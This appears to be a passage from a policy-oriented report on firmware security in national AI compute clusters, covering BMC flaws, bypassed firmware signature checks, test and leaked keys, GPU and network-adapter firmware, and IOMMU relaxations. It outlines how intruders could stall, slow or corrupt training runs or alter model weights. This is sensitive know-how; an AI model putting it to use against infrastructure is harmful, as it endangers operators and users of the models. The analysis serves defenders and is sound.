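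Fixes have been slow. Kerner described the "Lights Out" flaws as largely unpatched in August 2026, and Moore left one part of the DEF CON talk out of the published slides while vendors worked on fixes. runZero listed no corrected versions in its announcement and told owners to watch each vendor's advisories and set up a formal process for installing patches. A correction to OpenBMC's public code would also have to pass through each server maker, as AMI's patches did.

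IBM has fixed a different flaw. Its *Security Bulletin* reports that users of its OpenBMC version who had permission only to read settings could make themselves administrators, and it names the firmware release for Power11 servers that corrects this. An owner needs to know which release fixes each "Lights Out" flaw on each server model.

### Exposed servers at a GPU provider

Lava, a company that sells data centre security, ran its own internet scan on 6 May 2026. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 36,872 BMCs answered and 24,650 gave out a password hash before login, which is close to Moore's figure of 24,129. Both teams used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, so the scans are not fully independent.

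About a third of the codes could be cracked with public lists of common passwords or the known formats of factory passwords. On 2,340 BMCs, a named account such as "root" had a password from one of the public lists.

Factory passwords proved weaker than they look. Supermicro used to give every server the same password, and now prints a different random one on each chassis. The format allows about 141 trillion passwords, and Lava's researchers estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour. If an AI company leaves the factory password in place, one of its own servers might be able to crack it in that time.

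The researchers tested this at a US company that rents out GPU servers and whose published policy allows such tests. They picked two neighbouring addresses, both with current Supermicro boards, and recovered both factory passwords. BTW Media reports that they did not log in. The researchers told the company the same day, and it closed the exposure. The problem is therefore not confined to old or forgotten machines, though two servers are too few to show how common it is among GPU providers.

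Lava also found a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin in the notice panel of an older HPE server's login page. Someone had evidently gained enough access to change the page, but the note's claim that they had encrypted data is unconfirmed.

Supermicro accepted that the attack on its factory passwords was plausible. It repeated its advice to change them during installation and said it would consider longer passwords or a wider range of characters for future hardware.

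### Commands sent through cloud software

An intruder can also reach a BMC through software that has a legitimate connection to it, such as OpenStack Ironic, an open-source program that cloud operators use to prepare and manage physical servers. Ironic holds the passwords for the servers' BMCs and uses them to restart machines and install operating systems.

OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026), a notice from 8 July, describes a missing restriction in Ironic. Users with permission to deploy a server could add their own IPMI commands to the deployment steps. Ironic sent these commands to the server's BMC, although only system administrators should have been able to do this. *CVE-2026-54423* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.2. Engineers from Red Hat and Ericsson found it, and OpenStack's patches block such commands in the affected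 steps.

The flaw exposed BMCs only to cloud customers who had permission to deploy servers directly through Ironic. A separate management network would not have stopped those customers, because Ironic has to be on that network to work. The BMC would also have behaved correctly, since it would have received a valid command from a program with the right password. Many of the IPMI commands in Moore's inventory affect the host, so a state that rents out part of its cluster would need to examine the management software as carefully as the firmware.

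### What the flaws mean for an isolated cluster

Internet scans provide little information about a well-run AI cluster. They count addresses rather than data centres, and a BMC usually appears on the public internet because someone made a mistake. Moore told Kerner that the usual cause is a network port that picked up an address on the wrong network. If a state keeps its BMCs on a separate network, they would not appear in these counts.

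Isolation forces an intruder to start from inside, for example from a host or another BMC, but it does not remove the flaws. Eclypsium described how an intruder who had taken over a host could use the 2023 flaws to make the server shut down repeatedly, even with no cable in the BMC's network port. From one BMC, the intruder could send the same command to every vulnerable BMC on the management network. Eclypsium had seen no such attack, but a cluster of 12,500 identical nodes would be a good target because a flaw in one node's BMC is present in all of them.

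Eclypsium, runZero and Lava sell products or services that address the problems they publicise, so they have a reason to stress how bad an attack could be and how likely it is. Readers should be more cautious about those claims than about the existence of the flaws. AMI, Cisco, IBM and Supermicro have acknowledged flaws in their own products, and NVIDIA's researchers had no obvious interest in embarrassing a supplier of NVIDIA's own servers.

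None of these flaws is evidence that a maker or a government planted a backdoor. Moore does call BMCs "official backdoors", but this refers to the remote control they are designed to provide. The details mostly point to haste and old code. Moore found that three vendors' BMC software agreed at the start of a session to protect every command against tampering, then accepted commands without that protection. It is much more likely that three teams misread or neglected the same part of a complicated standard than that they coordinated a plot. In Dell's firmware, Moore also found a fallback encryption key named "TEMP_SECRET" that the developers had marked for removal before release.

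This does not clear the makers either. A supplier that wanted secret access could omit a length check or leave in a test password, and an inspector who found the flaw could not tell from the code alone whether it was deliberate. That distinction may not matter much for sabotage, because a foreign intelligence service with no influence over AMI or Supermicro could search the same firmware images as Moore's team and keep the flaws it found secret.

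## Firmware signing: who can install firmware, and how the checks fail

An intruder who gains administrator access to a BMC can do a lot of damage, but the owner can still remove them by fixing the flaw they used, deleting their accounts and changing the passwords. If the intruder replaces the BMC's firmware, those steps may no longer work. Most makers now try to prevent such replacements with digital signatures, which usually also stop owners from installing their own firmware.

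### How a signed update works

The maker creates two linked keys. The secret signing key produces signatures. The public key can only check them, so the maker can safely put a copy in every device.

Before releasing a firmware image, the maker runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing even one bit gives a completely different number, and with a good hash function nobody can find two files that give the same one. The maker signs this hash with the signing key and adds the signature to the image.

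When the device receives the update, it recomputes the file's hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If it doesn't, the device should reject the update. In *Broken Trust*, a study for the firmware security company Binarly, Ivanov (2025) found that Supermicro's version of this process generally uses a 512-bit hash and a 4,096-bit RSA key, both strong choices.

Signature checks depend on the device holding the right public key, because an intruder who could swap the key could get the device to accept firmware they had signed themselves. Some chip designers fix the key in hardware. Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust design from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, stores a 384-bit hash of the maker's public keys in fuses, tiny links that the factory can burn once and nobody can restore. Supermicro's BMCs instead read the public key from their own flash chip, where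 it is part of the firmware already running.

A check during an update protects only the normal update route. Someone who rewrites the flash chip directly, using a device clipped to the board, bypasses the check. Secure boot covers this case by checking the firmware every time the device starts. Fixed code built into the device checks the first program it loads, that program checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If one program in the chain fails to check the next, everything after it runs unchecked.

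The signature on an old firmware image stays valid after the maker finds flaws in the image, so an intruder could install the old image and exploit those flaws. To prevent this, a device stores a minimum version number and rejects any image with a lower one, a protection engineers call anti-rollback. Caliptra keeps the number in fuses, so it can only rise. Other fuses cancel individual keys, and one turns off the version check, so an owner would need to ask the chip's maker whether it had burned that fuse.

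### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the signing key approved exactly this image, which rules out changes by whoever ran the download site or carried the file. The signature does not show that the image is free of flaws or implants. Most of the flawed BMC software that researchers have described was the makers' official release, and a signature check would have accepted it.

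The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is the best-known case of a vendor signing malicious code. Intruders, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into SolarWinds' build system for its network management software and added malicious code. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it to thousands of customers as a normal update. Customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds makes ordinary software, but a firmware maker's build system could be compromised in the same way.

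*BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid, 2014), from the US standards institute NIST, sets out rules for signed BIOS updates and acknowledges some of these limits. The rules are not meant to stop a bad BIOS that arrives through the supply chain, or someone who physically replaces the BIOS chip. They also exclude firmware stored on add-in cards. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists this guideline among the standards for its recent servers. A buyer cannot infer from that listing that the network adapters and GPUs are covered, or what the BIOS code does.

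### The owner's limited say

NIST's newer guidelines extend signed updates to other devices, including network cards and embedded controllers. According to TechTarget, the maker authenticates an update and the owner authorises its installation. Caliptra divides these roles similarly. Slides from Hot Chips (2023), a chip design conference, describe it as running "vendor authored firmware only", with the owner's authorisation.

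Under this arrangement the owner can refuse the maker's firmware but cannot install anything else. A state could keep a version its engineers had inspected and decline every later one, but it would also keep any flaws that the later versions fixed. The device would reject a fix written by the state's own engineers, just as it would reject an intruder's implant, because neither would carry the maker's signature. Some makers offer ways to transfer control of the keys, but an owner cannot assume that a given device supports this.

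As an exception, NIST's BIOS rules allow a server to let an administrator who is physically at the machine install a BIOS image without a signature check. This would help a state that wanted to use its own BIOS, though someone would have to visit every node. It would also help a dishonest warehouse worker with physical access to the machine.

### Supermicro's signature check

In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed that an intruder could get modified BMC firmware past the signature check. NVIDIA's Alexander Tereshkin had found the flaw, CVE-2024-10237. An intruder needed administrator rights on the BMC to exploit it, but could then make their control permanent. Supermicro needed three rounds of patches and a year to fix it.

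The cryptography was sound, but the way the BMC decided what to hash was flawed. A BMC image contains several regions, including the program that starts the BMC, its Linux system and space for settings. The maker does not sign all of them, so the image includes a map that shows where each region is and which ones are signed. The BMC hashed the regions that the map listed as signed, but the map came from the uploaded file, and the BMC did not establish that Supermicro had written it. With an altered map, the BMC could check genuine signed content while installing something else.

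Supermicro's first patch restricted what the map could contain, but the BMC still did not confirm that the map was genuine. Binarly's researchers bypassed the patch through a new flaw, CVE-2025-7937, and found a similar one, CVE-2025-6198, in a second version of the check that other boards use. Supermicro published both flaws in September 2025 and explained that a crafted image could direct the check to a fake table in an unsigned region.

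The second version could be defeated on the X13SEM-F board that Binarly tested, despite two protections that should have made this harder. The check ran in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's main Linux system, but it used the same faulty logic. The board's root-of-trust feature also missed the altered firmware. Ivanov found that at BMC startup, only the first programs in the chain were checked, not the Linux kernel, the core of the BMC's operating system. Supermicro's list of boards with this flaw includes the H13DSG-OM, which its Security Center associates with the MI300X, an AMD GPU for AI work.

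Binarly's researchers then bypassed both September patches. In the firmware for the X12STW-F board, Supermicro had added new checks on the map but removed the ones from its first patch. The table shows the whole sequence.

| Made public | Flaw | Board in Binarly's tests | What became of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | X12STW-F | Binarly bypassed it |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | X12STW-F | Binarly bypassed it |
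| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | X13SEM-F | Binarly bypassed it |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | X12STW-F | Works, in version 01.08.08 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | X13SEM-F | Works, in version 01.06.10 |

Anti-rollback failed as well. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the notice on the last flaw in the table, reports that an X13SEM-F running what was then the latest firmware also accepted a much older version that predated the September patch. An intruder could have undone the patch by installing a genuine Supermicro file. Supermicro lists anti-rollback among its servers' security features but notes that some features may not apply to every product. A buyer would have to test whether it works on the model they are buying.

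Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed the January 2026 patches and concluded that they fix the problem. On the X12STW-F, the BMC now confirms that the map it reads is the one the signature covers. On the X13SEM-F, the new rules ensure that changing any important region changes the hash. Both boards also refuse the older firmware, but only because its layout breaks the new rules. The old signatures remain valid because Supermicro still uses the same signing key, which Ivanov recommended replacing. Ivanov also noted that the X13SEM-F's new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, outside the protected environment, so an intruder with full rights might be able to bypass it.

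Supermicro said it knew of no malicious use of the flaws it disclosed in January and September 2025. For one of the two flaws from January 2026, the official record in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026) includes CISA's assessment, which lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". This is some reassurance, but an owner might not notice a firmware implant. Binarly's chief executive told SecurityWeek, in *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack*, that the findings show "how fragile firmware validation can be". Binarly sells tools for detecting such flaws, but Supermicro confirmed each bypass, which supports that view in this case.

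Before the patches, an owner could in principle have used the same flaws to install their own BMC software. This would be a poor basis for a national cluster, because the owner would have to leave the flaws open to anyone else who gained administrator access. Still, a state that wants to control its own firmware loses an option each time a maker repairs its signature check.

### An example key in AMD's processors

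Unlike Supermicro's BMCs, which hashed the wrong material, AMD's processors hashed the right material but used an unsuitable hash function. The flaw affected microcode, the internal program that defines how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD issues signed microcode patches, which the BIOS or operating system loads when the server starts.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces the explanation given by the Google researchers who found the flaw. AMD's processors hashed each patch with CMAC, a function designed to let two parties who share a secret key detect changes to a message. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different message with the same result. Every processor needs the key to check patches, so an intruder who extracted it from one chip could use it against all the others.

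The key was an example key from a public NIST document, and AMD had used it from the first generation of its Zen processors to at least the fourth. With it, the researchers could make their own public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's. They could also make a patch with the same signature as something AMD had signed.

An intruder needed administrator rights on the host to exploit the flaw. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), they could then compromise the integrity of the processor's instructions, so that it might no longer calculate correctly, and the secrecy of its most privileged data. AMD also warned that the flaw could defeat the memory encryption that protects a customer's virtual machine from whoever runs the server.

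Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to server and board makers in December. The fix replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. AMD also updated a separate security processor so that the new check is in place before the main processor can load a tampered patch. Owners had to wait for a BIOS update from their server's maker. In January 2025, one of these makers, Asus, listed the fix on a public download page, where a Google researcher noticed it before the planned disclosure on 3 February. AMD added its newest server processors, the EPYC 9005 series, to the affected list on 7 April, a month after Google had published its tools and full details.

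The flaw does not affect the Intel processors in NVIDIA's DGX B300, but many other AI servers have AMD processors, and their owners should check that the BIOS includes the fix.

### Test keys and stolen keys

A signature scheme can also fail because the wrong people have the key. In July 2024, Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models used test keys that AMI had probably supplied as examples. The problem is known as PKfail because the test keys served as the Platform Key, the top key in UEFI secure boot. Anyone with the private half of that key can change which programs the BIOS will start before the operating system.

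Each manufacturer should create its own Platform Key. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, explains that test keys reached finished products because nothing in the process blocked them. Some of the keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. AMI replied that it provides these keys for development, not production. Phoenix Technologies, a rival BIOS supplier, said that every independent firmware company has had a customer who failed to replace a test key.

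Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, found untrusted keys in 791 of the 10,095 firmware images that people had submitted to Binarly's free checking service, or about 8 percent. The 791 images came from enterprise servers, cash machines and voting machines. The most common key, found in 230 images, was one whose secret half someone had accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub. One image contained a test key that Supermicro itself had made.

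Supermicro issued corrected BIOS versions, while Intel said its affected products were no longer supported. Owners could also fix the problem without the maker's help, because UEFI lets them replace the Platform Key, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool for doing so.

A leaked key is much harder to deal with if its hash is in fuses, as it is with Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the first part of the BIOS. According to slides from UEFI DevCon (2025), a firmware conference, devices remain vulnerable years after a leak of Boot Guard keys because nobody can change the fused hash. The fuses that stop an intruder from swapping the key also stop the maker from replacing it. Caliptra's cancellation fuses let the maker cancel a leaked key and switch to a second one, provided the second key is ready and its secret half has not leaked too.

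NVIDIA has also lost signing material. In early 2022, the extortion group LAPSUS$ broke into the company's network and stole employee passwords and internal data. INCIBE's *NVIDIA suffers cybersecurity incident* (2022) reports that the stolen data included two expired signing certificates, which people then used to sign malicious software. NVIDIA had used the certificates to sign drivers and programs, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. There is no indication that LAPSUS$ obtained the keys for GPU firmware, which would have been far more serious for AI clusters.

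The expiry dates on the leaked Nvidia certificates gave little protection. A security consultant told ITPro (*Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, 2022) that Windows would still install a driver signed with an expired certificate. Administrators could block the certificates, and the consultant expected Microsoft to add them to its revocation list. Windows can receive such a list over the internet, but a small controller that checks its firmware before it has a network connection can use only what is already stored in the device.

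### Could a government compel a signature?

A state might trust NVIDIA or Supermicro to guard their signing keys and still worry about the government that has power over them. US law matters most because AMD, AMI, Dell, HPE, Intel, NVIDIA and Supermicro are all American.

In the nearest legal test, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that a dead attacker had used. The phone belonged to the attacker's employer, a county government, which had agreed to the search. Apple would have had to write software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode, and to sign it, because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. Apple refused. The government withdrew its request in March after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. In a separate case that year, a judge in New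 York refused to order Apple to unlock a phone.

These cases leave the question open even for criminal investigations. An order to help sabotage another country's computers would be an intelligence matter, and any legal argument about it would probably be secret. A government might not need an order, since a company that depends on it for contracts and export licences could agree to a request. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader on paper, because it requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. That could matter to a state that buys servers from Huawei or H3C, though the law does not mention firmware or signing.

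The maker's technical ability is much less in doubt. A maker that can sign an official release can sign a malicious one, and devices will accept both. Delivering the malicious one is harder. An implant in the official release would reach every customer, including researchers who take such images apart. An image made for one customer would attract less attention, but someone would have to get it onto that customer's servers, through the update site, a warehouse or an earlier break-in. The maker could also restrict the implant to devices with particular serial numbers, which would make tests on any other server misleading because the implant wouldn't run there. The order against Apple included a similar restriction, meant to keep the software from working on other phones.

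No publicly known case shows a court or agency compelling a company to sign malicious server firmware. Such an order would be secret, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Stealing the key is a better-documented way for an intelligence service to get a signature. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron.

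A device cannot distinguish a signature made under compulsion or with a stolen key from any other valid signature. A state can make a targeted image riskier to send by comparing the hash of each update file with the hashes of copies that other customers received independently. This costs very little, and several states could do it together. The comparison would not detect an implant in the release that everyone gets.

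## Firmware in GPUs, network adapters and data-processing units

NVIDIA signs the firmware in its GPUs, network adapters and DPUs, so an owner can decline an update but cannot replace the firmware with its own. These devices affect a training run more directly than the BMC does, because the GPUs hold the model in memory and the adapters carry results between GPUs. An intruder who controlled their firmware could interfere with the run without changing the host's software.

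### How a GPU starts

NVIDIA introduced the Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs in 2022 and the Blackwell generation in 2024. The DGX B300 uses an improved Blackwell chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the four-step sequence by which both generations start. It is written for programmers working on an open-source driver, the host software that operates a device.

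1. When the GPU receives power, a small security processor called the FSP runs code that NVIDIA fixed in the chip's read-only memory. It does not need the host for this.
2. Once the host's operating system has loaded the driver, the driver waits for the FSP to finish and then sends it a message. The message gives the location of a loader in the host's memory, along with the loader's hash, a public key, a signature and some settings for the last step.
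3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the loader.
4. The loader checks and starts GSP-RM, the large program that manages the GPU from then on.

The FSP is the GPU's root of trust. The host supplies the public key together with the firmware, so the FSP must compare that key with something already in the chip, probably a hash of NVIDIA's key. The kernel documentation does not describe this comparison or any anti-rollback protection, so an owner would have to ask NVIDIA about both.

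Ampere, the generation before Hopper, needs much more help from the host. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* explains that these GPUs contain several small processors called Falcons, whose programs run at different levels of trust. Programs at the highest level can access almost everything on the chip, and hardware checks their signatures. One such program, FWSEC, comes from the GPU's flash chip. According to the same documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, this program checks and loads firmware for other small processors after a reset, and the driver later runs it again to restrict a region of memory to the most trusted code. The driver then loads a second trusted program, the Booter, which checks and starts GSP-RM. Later, GSP-RM must briefly give up its processor so that a more trusted program can load one last piece of firmware.

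In Hopper's design, the driver no longer performs most of these steps, so a compromised host has fewer chances to interfere, but the owner gains no extra control.

This account covers GPUs only up to Blackwell. For Rubin, the newest generation, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Prepares For Next-Gen GPUs* reports that NVIDIA has changed the register that drivers read to identify the type of GPU. That change has no obvious bearing on how the chip checks its firmware. Rubin may well start up the same way as Blackwell, but a state buying Rubin systems should ask NVIDIA to confirm this in writing.

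### GSP-RM, the driver inside the GPU

NVIDIA's driver used to run entirely on the host's processor. According to a note reproduced in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, NVIDIA has since moved part of it, called GSP-RM, to a separate processor inside the GPU, where it initialises the chip and manages it, including its power. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* gives speed as the reason for the move, because a processor inside the GPU can access the chip's internals with less delay than the host can. The driver uses this arrangement by default for every GPU generation since Turing, released in 2018.

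The program is large and has grown. threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* examined an early version in 2021, a single 34 MB file. In late 2023, the files for three generations of consumer GPU came to 62 MB. The Debian NVIDIA Maintainers' package for driver version 580.142 takes up 103 MB once installed. These figures exaggerate the growth because each package serves several GPU generations and newer packages cover more of them. An inspector would still have to examine tens of megabytes of machine code for one component of one server.

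Unlike most firmware in this report, GSP-RM comes with NVIDIA's driver as a file on the host's disk, and the host supplies it to the GPU when the driver starts. The owner can therefore copy the file, hash it and compare it with other customers' copies without opening a server. The 2021 file was an ordinary program for RISC-V, a publicly documented processor design, with its function names removed, and analysts have standard tools for such files. But a hash of the file on disk does not prove that a GPU is running it, because an intruder who controlled the host could show the owner one file and load another that NVIDIA had also signed.

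GSP-RM arrives with the driver, so the firmware inventory of the DGX B300 probably leaves it out, in which case the count of 24 images per node should be at least 25. Phoronix notes that the interface between the two halves of the driver is not stable, so each new driver version needs its own GSP-RM. A state that had inspected GSP-RM would have to freeze both it and the driver, or inspect the firmware again at each driver update.

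### What an open driver leaves closed

NVIDIA published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022 and now requires this open version for Blackwell GPUs. The published code covers only the host's half of the driver and works only on GPUs that have a GSP to run the closed half. A state could truthfully say that its cluster runs an open-source GPU driver while part of that driver remains closed. An inspector can use the published code to see every command that the host sends to GSP-RM, but not what GSP-RM does with those commands.

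Nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs, shows how much an open driver can depend on closed firmware. Its developers reverse-engineered much of NVIDIA's hardware. With the GTX 900 series in 2014, NVIDIA began to require its own signature on firmware that controls, among other things, the GPU's clock speed. Nouveau's developers could not produce that signature, and for years NVIDIA did not release signed firmware that would have let them raise the speed. The driver worked, but many cards stayed at their low startup speed.

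The deadlock ended in late 2023 when Nouveau adopted GSP-RM, gaining performance but giving up the attempt to do without NVIDIA's firmware. Phoronix reported that the firmware was optional for the RTX 20 and 30 series, though owners needed it for higher speeds, and compulsory from the RTX 40 series on. Nouveau also relies on NVIDIA's firmware for data-centre GPUs. In a 2025 discussion among kernel developers, *add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, one participant pointed out that the older firmware release did not support those GPUs, so the project had to take a newer one from NVIDIA.

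According to the Linux kernel documentation, a newer open-source driver, Nova, is due to replace Nouveau on GPUs that have a GSP. In *gpu*, Courtney (2026) reviews the thirteenth version of a patch set that would let Nova start Hopper and Blackwell chips. Nova will make the host-side code easier to read and maintain, but it too depends on GSP-RM.

AMD's Linux driver is open source and does more of the work on the host than NVIDIA's, with closed firmware handling jobs such as power management. A security processor inside the GPU checks that firmware before other parts of the chip can run it. In 2023, Phoronix put AMD's firmware at 80 MB for all its GPUs from more than a decade, including the Instinct data-centre models, and NVIDIA's at 62 MB for three generations. An owner of AMD hardware can therefore read a larger share of the code that manages the GPU, but cannot replace the closed firmware.

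Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the best-known Chinese alternative, look no more open. Huawei's installation guides describe a firmware package that contains the accelerator's own operating system and the software that controls its start-up and power. A state that bought Ascend chips to avoid depending on an American company would depend on a Chinese one for similar closed software.

### Which settings the firmware controls

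An administrator can change some of a GPU's behaviour without installing new firmware, using settings that NVIDIA calls knobs. The kernel documentation lists four examples: error correction in memory, the NVLink connections between GPUs, the division of one GPU among several virtual machines, and confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work so that the server's operator cannot read it. Each knob has an active value for the current session and a persistent one, which the GPU stores and applies the next time it starts.

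An intruder might therefore do lasting harm by changing a setting while leaving every firmware image genuine. An owner who checks only firmware hashes would miss the change. Reading the settings back is easy, but the GPU's own firmware supplies the values.

NVIDIA limits the hardware in some products far more severely than any of these controls would. It sold the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency, with the same kind of chip as its A100 data-centre GPU but much less usable speed and memory. At a hacker conference in Darmstadt in September 2026, Krohn announced that a group had unlocked the card's full computing speed and 64 GB of memory (Krohn, 2026, *FACEB13D exploit*). This shows that a manufacturer can restrict a GPU to a small fraction of its capacity, and that outsiders have removed such a restriction at least once. The card belongs to the Ampere generation, so the case does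 not establish that anyone could do the same to a Blackwell GPU.

### What could go wrong in a training run

The simplest sabotage would be to make GPUs stop. A large training job divides each step among thousands of GPUs that need one another's results, so one failed GPU can halt the job until operators restart it from the last saved copy of the model. Operators might not suspect an intruder, because such jobs are often interrupted anyway. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A saboteur who added one a day would raise that rate by about an eighth.

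Slowing a GPU could do more damage and attract less attention. GSP-RM manages the chip's power, which limits its clock speed. If one GPU in 100,000 takes 10 percent longer on each step and the others have to wait for it, the whole job can take nearly 10 percent longer, which is equivalent to losing about 9,000 GPUs. Good operators look for slow GPUs and take them out of service, so the fault would have to move between GPUs or come and go to last long.

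The firmware also affects how well the GPU protects its memory. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Error correction stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can detect most such faults and repair the small ones. Turning it off would let errors into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that flipped bits in a workstation GPU even with error correction on, then gained administrator rights on the host. Rowhammer attacks read the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The GPUs in this attack use GDDR6 memory, while data-centre GPUs such as the B300 use HBM, so the result may not apply to them.

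Firmware that made a GPU calculate wrongly would be the most worrying case. GSP-RM does not do the model's arithmetic, but it could affect the results in at least two ways. It could set the chip's voltage too low for its speed, which causes errors, as researchers showed with Intel processors in 2019. It could also change data in memory, because the GPU's small control processors can copy data to and from both the GPU's memory and the host's. A hardware unit restricts which addresses these processors may use, but the protection depends on which firmware sets the restrictions.

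In October 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) announced that NVIDIA and Eclypsium had jointly shown how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reported that a single compromised component could be enough to let an intruder change a model's weights. CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) described the effect as chatbots that give users faulty and dangerous answers.

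NVIDIA had little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in its customers' systems, so the demonstration deserves more weight than Eclypsium's usual warnings. The demonstration is better evidence about finished models than about training, because an intruder who edits a finished model can test the effect before acting. During training, later steps may correct an altered weight or make the damage worse, and it would be hard for the intruder to predict which. Random errors could still waste a lot of computing time. Meta traced six of its 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without reporting a fault, and those were accidents that Meta caught.

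### Network adapters between the GPUs

In each training step, every GPU calculates how the weights should change, and the GPUs then combine their results. Within a node, the data travels over NVLink. Between nodes, a network adapter reads the data directly from the GPU's memory and sends it to another adapter, which writes it into the receiving GPU's memory. The host's processors only set up these transfers.

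Fixed circuits do much of a ConnectX adapter's work, but its closed firmware configures them, handles errors and carries out commands from the host. Malicious firmware could slow a job by dropping or delaying traffic. It might also copy model weights to another network address or alter some of the numbers sent to another GPU.

The network's error checks might not reveal that an adapter had altered data. The sending adapter computes a checksum for each packet and the receiving adapter tests it, which catches accidental damage on the cable or in a switch. If the sending adapter changed the data before computing the checksum, the checksum would match the changed data. Programs on the GPUs could compute and compare their own checks, but this would slow them somewhat, and training software does not normally do it.

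### How an IOMMU limits a device

Without restrictions, a malicious adapter could use direct memory access to read or change everything in the host's memory. The IOMMU, hardware in the host's processor, limits which memory each device can access. The operating system keeps a table of permitted addresses for each device. When the adapter tries to read or write an address, the IOMMU looks it up in the table and either translates it to a physical address or, if it has no entry, blocks the request.

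A strict IOMMU would keep a malicious adapter away from passwords and the operating system, but it would not protect the data that the adapter has to handle, such as the weight updates it carries between GPUs.

Owners of AI clusters often relax the IOMMU because the lookups and detours take time. They can do so in several ways, with different effects.

| Relaxation | Why owners use it | What a malicious adapter could gain |
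|---|---|---|
| Passthrough mode | Avoids a lookup for each transfer | Access to all of the host's memory |
| Direct traffic between devices | Lets an adapter reach a nearby GPU without a detour through the host's processor | Access to other devices' memory that the IOMMU never checks |
| Translation by the device itself | Lets the adapter store past lookups and reuse them | A way to present a forbidden address as one the IOMMU has approved |
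| Delayed removal of permissions | Saves work when the host reuses memory | Brief access to memory that the host has given to another program |

Direct traffic between devices matters most for training. NVIDIA advises owners who run no virtual machines to turn off a feature that forces this traffic through the host's processor, because the rerouting can slow communication badly or make it hang.

In 2019, researchers from Cambridge, Rice University and SRI International tested such defences with a fake network card in a project called Thunderclap. They found that the main operating systems gave devices more access than they needed even when the IOMMU was on. On Linux, the card could bypass the IOMMU by marking its requests as already translated. Linux's developers then blocked this for devices on external ports, but the kernel still allows it for adapters inside the server.

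The owner controls all of these settings through the host's BIOS and operating system, making this one of the few protections against bad device firmware that a state can set up without the maker's help. A company that rents out virtual machines has to keep the IOMMU strict to separate its customers from one another. A state that runs a single training job on the whole cluster has a reason to relax it, and its engineers may have done so for speed without treating it as a security decision.

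### A BlueField card as a second server

A BlueField-3 card contains a ConnectX adapter, up to 16 Arm processor cores, memory, storage and a BMC. The Arm cores run Linux, and administrators can log in to the card as they would to a server. In its usual mode, the card's own system controls what the host can send and receive, so it can enforce network rules even after an intruder has taken over the host. The card can also work as a plain adapter without using the Arm cores.

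The DGX B300's cards serve the storage network, so training data and saved copies of the model pass through them. An intruder on one of these cards might be able to copy or change both.

Owners can change more on a BlueField card than on a GPU or a ConnectX adapter, but only in its upper layers. On cards that NVIDIA ships with secure boot enabled, control is divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the card | Who decides what it runs |
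|---|---|
| Linux system and programs on the Arm cores | The owner, who can modify NVIDIA's system or install another |
| Keys that approve this Linux system at start-up | The owner, who can add keys of their own |
| First start-up programs of the Arm cores | NVIDIA, through its signature |
| Firmware of the network adapter | NVIDIA, through its signature |
| Firmware of the card's BMC | NVIDIA, through its signature |

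A state could build the card's Linux system from source code its engineers had read, and sign it with its own key. That would be progress, because that system does much of the card's security work. But the closed adapter firmware would still handle the traffic beneath it, and the BMC could still restart the card or install a different system.

### Flaws that NVIDIA has disclosed

NVIDIA calls the second BMC, the one in the GPU tray, the HGX Management Controller, or HMC. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that an administrator of the main BMC could become administrator of the HMC on Hopper boards (CVE-2024-0114, severity score 8.1). Six months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) recorded a flaw with the same effect on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems.

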